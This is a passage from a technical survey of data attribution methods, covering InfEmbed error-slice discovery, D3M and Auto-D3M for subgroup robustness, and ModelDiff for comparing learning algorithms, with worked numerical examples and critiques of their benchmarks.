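The bound is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 for both B and C. It is nearly exact for B but far too high for C, because the training data influence A and C in almost the same way. The bound ensures that test examples with nearby embeddings have similar influence explanations, but InfEmbed may still put examples with similar explanations in different slices, because their embeddings can be further apart. Using the exact distances could avoid this, since they depend only on the embeddings and the $D \times D$ matrix $\sum_n \mu(z'_n)\mu(z'_n)^\top$.

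The bound also applies only to the approximate influence, so it does not show that the scores match what would happen after retraining. Influence functions that used last-layer gradients did poorly when tested against retraining on CIFAR-10.

### Why errors end up in the same slice

If InfEmbed uses only the last layer, the dot product of two loss gradients has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z') = (y - p)^\top (y' - p') \; x^\top x'$$

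Here $x$ is the penultimate-layer representation, $y$ is a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ contains the predicted probabilities. Two examples are similar if their representations are similar and the model makes the same kind of mistake on both.

Suppose a classifier for boats and planes gives several photographs the same representation, of length one. If it assigns a photograph of a boat 20% probability for "boat" and 80% for "plane", $y - p$ is (0.8, −0.8). If it correctly assigns 95% to "boat", $y - p$ is (0.05, −0.05).

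| Pair of photographs | Product |
|---|---|
| Two boats classified as planes | 1.28 |
| Boat classified as plane, boat classified correctly | 0.08 |
| Two boats classified correctly | 0.005 |
| Boat classified as plane, plane classified as boat | −1.28 |

Attribution vectors for confident, correct predictions all lie close to zero, while those for errors lie further out, in directions that depend on the true and predicted labels. Wang and colleagues point out that examples in the same slice therefore tend to share both labels, whereas Domino needs a hard-to-tune parameter to achieve this.

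But the same property makes a slice's low accuracy weak evidence that InfEmbed has found a useful slice. Each test example's embedding depends on its true label, so clustering partly sorts examples by whether the model got them right. The slices are useful if they separate errors with different causes, which accuracy does not measure. InfEmbed also cannot place a new, unlabelled example in a slice, because it needs the label to compute the embedding.

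### Searching for slices below an accuracy threshold

InfEmbed runs k-means on the influence embeddings of the test set. Wang and colleagues found it helpful to rescale the cluster centres to a standard length in each round, perhaps because this limits the effect of outliers.

The user must choose the number of slices, which is rarely obvious. A variant called InfEmbed-Rule asks instead for a maximum accuracy and a minimum size:

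1. Start with the whole test set as one group.
2. If the group is large enough and its accuracy is low enough, report it as a slice and leave it whole.
3. If the group is too small, discard it.
4. Otherwise, split it into a few clusters with k-means and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each cluster.

Wang and colleagues split each group into three and got similar results when splitting into two. The search stops as soon as a group meets the rule, which covers accuracy and size but not coherence, so a large slice may still contain errors with several causes.

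To look for the cause, they sum the influence embeddings in a slice and take the dot product of this sum with each training example's embedding. They call the training examples with the most negative dot products slice opponents. According to the influence scores, these examples increase the total loss on the slice the most.

### Results on benchmarks with planted errors

The main test used dcbench, a collection of 1,235 trained models with known causes of error. Each model was trained on data altered to make a subclass rare, introduce a spurious correlation, or corrupt some labels. The score is precision at ten, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked members that belong to the planted slice. Each cell of the following table gives the value for Domino first, then InfEmbed.

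| Data | Rare subclass | Spurious correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Medical images | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Medical time series | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, with the largest lead on rare subclasses in natural images. Wang and colleagues also report that it outperformed Domino in 1,219 of the 1,235 settings. That count is hard to reconcile with an average lead of only 0.02 for correlations in medical images, because two methods' precision at ten on a single slice can differ only in steps of 0.1.

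They also report that InfEmbed's slices were more coherent than Domino's in all 1,219 of those settings. But they measured coherence by the k-means objective on influence embeddings, which InfEmbed minimises, so the result is weak evidence that the errors have the same cause.

Precision at ten is also a lenient measure. The version in *CB-SLICE* (2026) pairs each planted slice with the discovered slice that matches it best, so a method that returns many slices has more chances of a good match. Ten correct examples are enough for a perfect score, even if the planted slice has hundreds of members. *CB-SLICE* therefore also reports how much of the planted slice the matching slice contains.

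A second benchmark, SpotCheck, uses synthetic images in which the model must detect a square. Features such as the background or the colour of an object create blindspots, where the model fails. Wang and colleagues reproduced part of this benchmark:

| Method | Blindspots found | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.85 | 0.07 |
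| InfEmbed | 0.91 | 0.15 |

They describe this as an improvement on PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional version of the network's representations together with its confidence. However, InfEmbed's lead of 0.06 is smaller than its stated uncertainty of 0.09, and its false discovery rate is twice as high. Replacing k-means with spectral clustering gave a discovery rate of 0.89, and DBSCAN gave 0.92. The choice of clustering algorithm therefore mattered little here, unlike in the experiments on penultimate-layer representations.

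Later work makes the dcbench results look less certain. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on the 886 public settings, all of which use natural images. They found that the model was more accurate on some planted slices than it was overall, so they scored only the worst slice in each setting.

| Method and evaluation | Rare subclass | Spurious correlation | Noisy labels |
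|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, Wang and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Domino, Yu and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| InfEmbed, Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| MCSD, Yu and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Domino's scores differ by 0.08 to 0.13 between the two evaluations, about as much as InfEmbed's lead over Domino on correlations and noisy labels. The table therefore does not show that InfEmbed beats MCSD, Yu and colleagues' new method, which looks for high-loss examples that are neighbours in an embedding from a pretrained network. Yu and colleagues describe InfEmbed but do not test it. It is also absent from the baselines listed in *CB-SLICE* and in *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for errors on individual objects within images. The original paper is still the main quantitative evidence for InfEmbed.

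*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) offers some support for the underlying idea in a different setting, the clustering of language models' training texts. Texts in the same cluster had more similar influence when the clusters were based on influence rather than meaning, and the cluster's average was a better guide to each text's influence. So similarity in meaning is an imperfect substitute for similarity in influence, though these clusters contain training data, not errors.

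### What the case studies show

Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed-Rule to a ResNet-18 image classifier with 69% accuracy on ImageNet. They looked for slices of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy, and found 25 slices containing 954 images, with a combined accuracy of 34.9%. These slices contain about 620 errors, which is about 40% of all errors if the test set has 5,000 images, as they report, but only 4% if they used the usual ImageNet validation set of 50,000.

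Most images in one slice show sidewinders, which the network often classifies as horned vipers. The slice's strongest opponents are pictures of horned vipers. Another slice combines vine snakes and analogue clocks, which a person would probably not have grouped together. Its opponents include barometers, odometers and a gong. Wang and colleagues see a clock hand in each and suggest that the network confuses clock hands with snakes.

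The explanation is plausible, but it comes from looking at a few images. The opponents are also test images, used in place of the training set to simplify the search, so they cannot have caused the errors. They can at most resemble the training images that did.

The second case study used AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. A BERT classifier misclassified 475 of the 7,600 test articles. With 25 clusters, InfEmbed found nine slices on which the classifier's accuracy was at most 10%. These slices contain 452 articles, with a combined accuracy of 3%, and include about 92% of all the errors.

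This coverage is less impressive than it looks, because sorting the errors by true and predicted label would also cover all of them, in groups with 0% accuracy. With four categories, there would be at most 12 such groups. One of the slices consists of 45 business articles, all classified as world news. They mention places such as Nigeria and the Ivory Coast, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model treats any country name as a sign of world news. Another slice has 139 articles, mostly labelled "science and technology" but classified as "business". Many are about the finances of technology companies, so the labels may be wrong. Both groups could have been found from the true and predicted labels alone. The vine snakes and clocks are a better example of what influence embeddings could add.

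In the third case study, Wang and colleagues introduced a known cause of error. They trained networks to assign hand x-rays to one of five age groups, adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image in the mid-puberty group but leaving the test images unchanged. For each signal, InfEmbed-Rule found two slices with low accuracy, and the worse one consisted mainly of mid-puberty x-rays. About 80% of that slice's opponents were training images with the added signal.

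These opponents belong to the same class as the errors. Training images usually help the network classify other images of their class, but these seem to hurt, which suggests that the network learned the signal instead of the anatomy. However, the signal was on every mid-puberty training image and on no others, so the opponents necessarily share both a class and the signal. A harder test would add the signal to only half of the class and check whether the opponents come mainly from that half.

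None of these case studies includes retraining without the opponents, so the claimed causes remain untested. Yu and colleagues, however, tested their slices by retraining. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, one slice consisted mainly of blond men. They added images like those in their slices to the training data, using existing labels for sex to find the blond men. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random images, which controls for the possible benefit of more data, raised it to 42.4%.

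### D3M: removing the training examples that hurt a group

D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels), from *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), includes retraining as part of the method. It is meant to raise worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. In the paper's main example, a classifier must decide whether a face from CelebA is young or old. Most of the young people in the training set are women and most of the old people are men, so the classifier can use sex as a shortcut and then fails on old women and young men.

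The method needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training set:

1. Compute a TRAK vector $\tau(z)$ for each validation example.
2. Average the vectors within each group $g$ to get $\tau(g)$. Coordinate $i$ estimates the effect of training example $i$ on the group's average output.
3. Combine the groups into one group alignment score per training example:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g \exp(\beta \ell_g)\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g'} \exp(\beta \ell_{g'})}$$

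4. Remove the training examples with negative scores and train a new classifier on the rest.

Here $\ell_g$ is the original classifier's average loss on group $g$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much more the difficult groups count. At $\beta = 0$ all groups count equally, and as $\beta$ grows the worst group increasingly dominates. Jain and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ throughout and do not tune it.

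Suppose a training image has a weight of 0.5 for a majority group and −0.3 for a minority group. Its score then depends on how badly the classifier does on the minority:

| Majority loss | Minority loss | Share of majority in the score | Share of minority in the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.08 |

D3M keeps the image in the first case and removes it in the second.

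The usual alternative is balancing, which discards random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. The age task has 40,000 training images in the majority groups and 10,000 in the minority groups, so balancing removes 30,000. Jain and colleagues report that D3M needs to remove only about 10,000, which is still a fifth of the training set. They also find that removing images with D3M improves accuracy faster than removing the same number at random from either the whole training set or the majority groups. D3M's cut-off at zero removes slightly more images than would be best.

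The following table shows worst-group accuracy on four tasks. CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds resemble the tasks used to test GEORGE. In MultiNLI, a model decides how two sentences relate, and it can use negation words as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction".

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
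| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Balancing by removal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Balancing by resampling | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

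JTT gives extra weight to training examples that a first network misclassifies, DFR refits the last layer on balanced validation data, and GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group. D3M beats balancing by removal on all four tasks. Among methods that use only validation labels, it comes first on every task except Waterbirds, where DFR has an advantage because it trains on the validation images, which include 133 from the worst group, while the training set has only 56.

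Average accuracy over the groups rose too, from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds, so the worst group's gains did not come from making the classifier equally bad on every group. The classifier improved after retraining, and random removals had less effect, which is strong evidence that the scores, taken together, identify harmful training data.

### Which training images does D3M remove?

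CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, so Jain and colleagues could check which kinds of face had the lowest scores. Young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows or stubble were among the lowest-scoring groups. Many of these images appear to be mislabelled, such as those where platinum blond hair is labelled as grey.

They then removed every image in five such subpopulations, regardless of its individual score, and worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. The groups therefore matter to the classifier, and a person could have described them in words. But three of the five consist of old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns, who are mostly men and so belong to a majority group. Removing them also makes the training set more balanced, which could explain the gain, since ordinary balancing reached 68.5%. Separating the two explanations would require removing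 the same number of other old men.

### Finding the group without labels

D3M needs someone to know which groups to label. Auto-D3M tries to infer the groups with PCA. For each class, it computes the first principal component of the validation examples' TRAK vectors and splits the class in two at a threshold on the component's scores. Jain and colleagues set the threshold so that the part with lower accuracy contains 35% of the class. Auto-D3M then runs D3M with these pseudo-groups in place of the group labels.

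A hidden group on which the model fails presumably depends on different training examples than the rest of its class does. If this is the largest difference within the class, the first component should reveal the group.

TRAK vectors are better suited to this than influence embeddings. If $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class and $p$ its predicted probability, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta f$$

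InfEmbed uses the left-hand side for its test examples, so the vectors for confident, correct predictions shrink towards zero. TRAK uses $\nabla_\theta f$ for its targets, without the factor $1-p$. A blond man the network classifies correctly can therefore be close to one it misclassifies, and the first component is less likely to separate examples merely by whether the network classified them correctly.

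Auto-D3M did considerably better than ordinary training on all four tasks and slightly better than D3M on CelebA-Age. On Waterbirds and CelebA-Blond, it also did better than GEORGE did with the original network's representations, although the training setups differ.

### Is the first component the spurious feature?

The accuracy figures support the assumption only indirectly. Jain and colleagues do not report how well the pseudo-groups match the known groups or compare them with random splits of the same size. On MultiNLI, they did not use the assumption. They explain in a footnote that they chose the component by inspection, looking for one that separated sentences with and without negation. The 75.0% figure for that task therefore relied on knowing the shortcut in advance, and the first component presumably captured something else.

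There is a simple reason why this can happen. Suppose a feature divides a class into two parts with shares $q$ and $1-q$, and the average attribution vectors of the two parts are a distance $a$ apart. The feature then contributes a variance of

$$a^2\, q(1-q)$$

A spurious background that is missing from 5% of the images contributes $0.0475a^2$, while a harmless difference in pose that splits the class in half contributes $0.25a^2$. When the two directions are at right angles, the background comes first only if its effect on the vectors is at least 2.3 times as large. PCA therefore favours common features over rare ones, although models often do worst on the rarest groups. A validation set with more examples of the rare group makes the problem easier, which may have helped on Waterbirds.

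Fixing the share at 35% adds a second assumption. Only 6% of the people labelled blond in CelebA-Blond are men. If the validation set has a similar mix, at least five out of six members of the lower-scoring pseudo-group are women, even if it contains every man. Worst-group accuracy still rose to 83.8%, so D3M seems to tolerate very impure groups, and a good result does not prove that PCA found the right group.

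Jain and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet, which has no group labels. They focused on seven classes and looked at the images at the two ends of the first component. For tench, a kind of fish, the component separated pictures with and without a person. For cauliflower, it separated cooked from raw. They then assigned groups by hand according to these descriptions, ran D3M with the hand-assigned groups, and compared it with Auto-D3M. Their appendix gives worst-group accuracies for four classes:

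| Class | Feature | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Colour of coat | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Tench | Person in picture | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or raw | 63.6% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its original level. The results confirm that these components correspond to training data that affects the worst group. But each class has only 50 test images, so the 1.9-point gain for tench with Auto-D3M amounts to less than one additional image classified correctly. The features also match weaknesses found in earlier studies, which is reassuring for these classes. It is still unknown how often the first component is a spurious feature in the other 993 classes.

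### Why the data cannot settle which features are spurious

PCA does not distinguish properties of the labelled object, such as a wolf's coat colour or whether a cauliflower is cooked, from things outside it, such as a person holding a fish. This is because a component describes which training images the predictions depend on and contains no information about what the label is supposed to mean.

A better algorithm would not remove this limit. In a collection of photographs where nearly every boat is on water, water is a spurious feature if the label means "boat" but part of the definition if it means "boat at sea". The images and labels could be identical in both cases, and then the trained networks and their attribution vectors would be too. Any method that uses only this information must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

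Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a similar argument about deliberate tampering. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to a few training images so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network towards "cat". They also showed that a tennis ball works as a trigger in the unmodified dataset, because adding one to a picture can make a network predict "tennis ball".

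Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. For example, a hat in a cat photo could be either. Their method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, the one for which each additional training example changes the model's output the most. Auto-D3M makes a comparable assumption when it takes the component with the most variance. Both methods can work well when their assumptions hold, but a strong, legitimate feature would meet the same criteria.

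Jain and colleagues recognise that, in their own setting, one could take any classifier that makes mistakes and define a group of only those mistakes, so worst-group accuracy would be zero. The task is solvable only because people care about some groups and not others.

That information has to come from outside the attribution vectors. It can come from a second learning algorithm used as a reference, as in Shah and colleagues' work, or from a person who decides what the label should mean. In the ImageNet experiment, a person described candidate groups found with PCA, and the hand-assigned groups gave results at least as good as the automatic ones in all four classes.

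## How can two learning algorithms be compared by the training data they rely on?

Attribution vectors alone lack a reference for comparison, which a second learning algorithm can supply. Suppose networks trained one way recognise boats partly by the water around them, while networks trained another way on the same photographs do not. The training data then allow a network to use water as a feature but do not require it to. The comparison reveals this feature, but a person must still decide whether a boat classifier should use it.

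Such differences often don't show up in accuracy. Shah and colleagues cite a study of ImageNet networks that had accuracies within 1% of each other but varied considerably in how much they relied on shape. Their method, ModelDiff, looks for features that one algorithm's models use and another's do not, without requiring the user to guess those features in advance. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) presented a two-stage version with a single case study in a workshop paper, *A Unified Framework for Comparing Learning Algorithms*.

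### What counts as a difference

ModelDiff compares the models that two algorithms tend to produce, rather than two particular networks. Shah and colleagues define an algorithm's model class as the distribution of models it produces when applied to randomly drawn datasets, so disagreements caused only by the random seed do not count.

Two model classes differ, in this view, if they use different features. Instead of defining a feature, Shah and colleagues define a distinguishing transformation. This is a function $F$ that changes an input, for example by pasting a patch of water into a photograph, and that shifts the predictions of one algorithm's models but not the other's. For a chosen label $y_c$, such as "boat", the effect of $F$ on the models of algorithm $i$ is

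$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_i(F(x), y_c) - L_i(x, y_c)\right]$$

Here $L_i(x, y)$ scores a model from algorithm $i$ on input $x$ and label $y$, for example by its margin, and the average is over inputs and training runs. $F$ is an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-distinguishing transformation of algorithm 1 with respect to algorithm 2 if, for some label, it has a large effect on algorithm 1's models and a small effect on algorithm 2's. One parameter sets the minimum effect on algorithm 1's models, and the other sets the maximum effect on algorithm 2's.

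The label $y_c$ is the same for every input, so if a patch of water makes algorithm 1's networks lean towards "boat" even on photographs of frogs, that counts towards the effect. The effect is an average, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. A patch that raised the margin by 2 on half of the photographs and lowered it by 2 on the rest would have an effect of zero, even though the networks respond to it.

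Many transformations meet this definition but reveal little. For almost any two algorithms, one could compute an adversarial change, a pattern too faint to see that changes the predictions of one set of networks but not the other. One could also distort the photographs until they resemble nothing in the dataset and the two sets of networks happen to disagree. Shah and colleagues exclude both cases by requiring transformations to be informative, which means they must capture a feature that occurs naturally in the data and is meaningful to people.

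Shah and colleagues consider it futile to search directly for transformations that mean something to a person, because that property has no formula and the number of possible transformations is enormous. ModelDiff instead searches for groups of test examples on which the two algorithms use the training data differently. A person then infers the transformation from the group.

### Why not compare activations or predictions?

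The usual way to compare two networks is to measure how similar their internal activations are. A unit in one network has no fixed counterpart in another, so these measures ask how well the two sets of activations can be aligned. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this by comparing similarities between examples. In its linear form, it subtracts the average activation, computes the dot product between every pair of examples in each network, and puts the results into two matrices, $K$ and $M$. The score is the cosine between these matrices:

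$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}}$$

Two networks can have a high CKA score and still detect different features. Suppose both are given two photographs of boats on water and two of planes in the sky. One network detects water, and its activations on the four photographs are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The other detects hulls, and its activations are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Every entry of $M$ is four times the matching entry of $K$, so the CKA is exactly 1. But the networks would respond differently to a photograph of a boat on a trailer, which shows a hull but no water.

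A low score is no more helpful, because it does not identify the feature responsible. Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that such measures sometimes miss functional differences between models. CKA also compares two fixed networks, so its score mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the random seed. Datamodels can provide an overall score too, the average cosine between the two algorithms' embeddings, but this would not identify a feature either.

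Comparing individual neurons gives more detail when neurons in one model have counterparts in the other. *AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025) traces, neuron by neuron, how language models with identical architectures diverge after changes such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This suits variants of one model better than networks trained separately from scratch, because the variants' neurons presumably still correspond.

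Another approach is to compare the models' predictions and ignore their internals. Earlier studies measured how often two models give the same answer, or identified the examples on which a larger language model does worse than a smaller one. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, look for the regions of the input space where two models' outputs differ. Such methods can find a difference only where it shows in the outputs. If every boat in the test set is on water, the water detector and the hull detector give the same answers, so comparing those answers can't distinguish them.

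To check whether ModelDiff depends on disagreements between the two algorithms' predictions, Shah and colleagues reran it on only the test examples where the algorithms' most common predictions matched. They then compared each of the six training directions they had studied in detail with its new counterpart. The cosine similarity was at least 0.977 for five of them and 0.740 for the sixth.

In two of the three comparisons behind these figures, both algorithms had accuracies of over 80%, so the filter probably left most of the test set in place and could hardly have changed the result much. The third comparison is more informative because the accuracies were about 89% and 64%, which means the filter probably removed at least a quarter of the test set. The two directions still had cosines of 0.977 and 0.740. The experiment shows that ModelDiff does not depend on disagreements about the label.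 Outputs may still be useful for comparing algorithms, since two algorithms can agree on the label and have quite different margins.

### The ModelDiff algorithm

ModelDiff requires both algorithms to use the same training set, so that their datamodels share coordinates. It has six steps:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test example under each algorithm and divide each one by its length. Shah and colleagues use a subsampling fraction of 50% and train between 50,000 and 120,000 models per algorithm.
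2. For each test example, subtract from algorithm 1's datamodel its projection on algorithm 2's. What remains is the residual datamodel. Because both vectors have length one, it is

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \left(\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}\right)\theta^{(2)}$$

3. Run PCA on the residual datamodels of all test examples. Each of the leading components is a training direction, a vector of weights over the training examples.
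4. For each training direction, collect the test examples whose residual datamodels align with it most closely. They form a distinguishing subpopulation.
5. Look at these examples and guess which feature they share.
6. Edit other inputs to add that feature, and measure how the predictions of both algorithms' models change.

Swapping the algorithms in step 2 gives residuals for features that algorithm 2's models use and algorithm 1's do not.

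Suppose the target is a photograph of a yacht on blue water, and the normalised datamodels give these weights to three training photographs:

| Training photograph | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Projection | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht on blue water | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| Ferry on blue water | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Yacht on a trailer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.384 | −0.384 |

Both algorithms rely on the photograph most like the target. Algorithm 1 also relies on the other picture with water, while algorithm 2 also relies on the other picture of a yacht. The cosine between the two datamodels is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the projection of algorithm 1's datamodel onto algorithm 2's is 0.64 times algorithm 2's datamodel. Subtracting this projection from algorithm 1's datamodel leaves a residual of (0.288, 0.6, −0.384), with a length of 0.768.

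As expected, the ferry has the largest coordinate in the residual, but the other two coordinates are harder to interpret. The yacht on blue water still has a weight of 0.288 even though both algorithms depend on it equally, and the yacht on a trailer has a negative weight even though algorithm 1 does not depend on it at all. Subtracting one datamodel from the other would give (0, 0.6, −0.6), which looks simpler.

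The advantage of the projection is that reweighting the training set along the residual changes algorithm 1's prediction but not algorithm 2's. This reweighting gives more weight to photographs with positive coordinates and less to those with negative ones. The resulting change in the target's output is proportional to 0.8 × 0.288 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.59 for algorithm 1 and to 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.384 = 0 for algorithm 2. Reweighting along the simple difference would affect both, by 0.36 in opposite directions.

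Suppose that ten test photographs of yachts have these datamodels, and that every other test example has the same datamodel under both algorithms, so its residual is zero. The first component is then the yachts' residual scaled to length one, (0.375, 0.781, −0.5), and the ten yachts form the distinguishing subpopulation. A person who sees ten yachts on blue water might guess "yacht" or "water", and the training photograph of the ferry is the evidence for "water".

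### What the residuals leave out

Dividing each datamodel by its length discards how strongly the margin depends on the training data overall. If every training example affects algorithm 2's margins twice as much as algorithm 1's, the normalised datamodels are identical and the residuals are zero. This is probably desirable, since margins can have different scales under different algorithms.

The projection also removes dependence of the opposite sign. If a target's datamodels were (0.8, 0.6, 0) for algorithm 1 and (−0.8, −0.6, 0) for algorithm 2, the training examples that help algorithm 1 would hurt algorithm 2, yet the residual would again be zero. Two algorithms trained on the same labels are unlikely to disagree so completely, but partial reversals also shrink the residual.

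Pre-training exposes another limitation. When Shah and colleagues compare networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch, they treat pre-training as part of the learning algorithm, and the datamodels cover only the smaller dataset that both algorithms share. ModelDiff can detect a tendency learned from ImageNet if it changes which of the shared images the network depends on, but it cannot trace that tendency to the ImageNet images that produced it.

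The PCA step also favours differences that affect many test images, just as it favours common features within a class. If the two algorithms treat only a few test images differently, those images may have large residuals but still contribute too little variance to appear in the leading components.

Errors in the datamodels matter more here than in earlier uses of the embeddings, because subtraction removes much of what the two vectors share but leaves the errors. If $c$ is the cosine between two normalised datamodels, the residual has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Even a cosine of 0.99 leaves a residual of length 0.14, and 0.9 leaves 0.44.

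Shah and colleagues tested how stable the Waterbirds datamodels were by estimating them from 5,000 models instead of 50,000. The average cosine between the two versions was above 0.9, and the top ten principal components of each explained similar shares of the variance in the other. They conclude that a tenth of the models is enough to recover similar datamodels. But at a cosine of 0.9, comparing the two versions for the same algorithm would leave residuals more than half as long as those in the yacht example.

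PCA offers some protection, because errors that are independent across targets do not share a common direction. However, all targets under one algorithm share a pool of models, so their errors are not fully independent. Shah and colleagues do not report a natural control, which would be to train two separate pools of models with the same algorithm and run ModelDiff on them. Any training directions it found would be noise, and their size would show how strong a direction must be to stand out from noise.

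### The explained-variance gap

Before looking at any pictures, we can ask whether a training direction matters more to algorithm 1 than to algorithm 2. Let $\Theta^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(2)}$ be the two datamodel matrices and $u$ a training direction of length one. Shah and colleagues define the explained-variance gap as

$$\Delta(u) = \lVert \Theta^{(1)}u \rVert^2 - \lVert \Theta^{(2)}u \rVert^2$$

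Each term is the sum of $(\theta_x \cdot u)^2$ over all test examples $x$. Their proposition links the gap to what would happen if someone changed the training set. Start from random subsets that include each training example with probability 1/2, and call this distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$. Then change the probability for example $i$ to $(1+u_i)/2$ and call the new distribution $\mathcal{D}_u$. Since $u$ has length one, every $u_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so these are valid probabilities. Let $m_0(x)$ and $m_u(x)$ be the expected outputs on target $x$ under these two distributions. The sensitivity of $x$ to $u$ is the squared difference between them:

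$$s_u(x) = \left(m_u(x) - m_0(x)\right)^2$$

The proof assumes that the datamodels are exact, so that $f(x; S') = \theta_0 + \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}$. Entry $i$ of the indicator vector has an expected value of $(1+u_i)/2$ under $\mathcal{D}_u$ and 1/2 under $\mathcal{D}_0$. The constant cancels, and the change in expected output is

$$\sum_i \theta_{x,i}\left(\frac{1+u_i}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\,\theta_x \cdot u$$

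Squaring gives $s_u(x) = \frac{1}{4}(\theta_x \cdot u)^2$. Adding up over all test examples and subtracting algorithm 2's total from algorithm 1's gives

$$\sum_x s_u^{(1)}(x) - \sum_x s_u^{(2)}(x) = \frac{1}{4}\,\Delta(u)$$

Shah and colleagues state the result without the factor of 1/4, which would be exact if we coded an absent training example as −1 instead of 0. The factor is the same for both algorithms, so it doesn't change the sign of the gap or the ranking of training directions.

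For the yacht on blue water, the training direction (0.375, 0.781, −0.5) changes the probabilities as follows:

| Training photograph | Old probability | New probability | Algorithm 1's weight | Algorithm 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht on blue water | 50% | 69% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ferry on blue water | 50% | 89% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Yacht on a trailer | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.6 |

Without the constant, the expected output starts at 0.70 for both algorithms. It rises to 1.08 for algorithm 1 and stays at 0.70 for algorithm 2. The squared change for algorithm 1 is 0.148, a quarter of 0.59.

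### Why each component needs its own check

The proof assumes an exact datamodel. Real datamodels are not exact, but this matters less when the reweighting is gentle. When examples enter the subsets independently, a least-squares weight measures an example's average influence, which is also the rate at which the expected output changes with that example's probability of inclusion. If the probabilities change little enough, interactions between training examples become negligible and the formula holds approximately even for a nonlinear model. A direction spread evenly over 50,000 training images would change each probability by only about 0.2 percentage points, although interactions among thousands of images could still add up.

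Normalisation is harder to reconcile with the proposition, which concerns the models' actual outputs. Suppose a target's original datamodels are (0.5, 0) under algorithm 1 and (2.4, 3.2) under algorithm 2. After scaling to length one, they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and for $u = (1, 0)$ the gap is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Adding the first training example changes algorithm 1's margin by 0.5 and algorithm 2's by 2.4, yet the positive gap suggests that the example matters more to algorithm 1. The normalised gap compares each algorithm's response with its own overall sensitivity, so its sign can differ from that of the gap in actual outputs.

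Nor does the projection guarantee a positive gap. It makes each target's residual orthogonal to algorithm 2's datamodel for that target, but a principal component combines the residuals of many targets, and algorithm 2 may depend on the same training examples when it classifies something else. Here is a case with two training images and five targets:

| Number of targets | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Residual |
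|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.168, 0.224) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.168, −0.224) |

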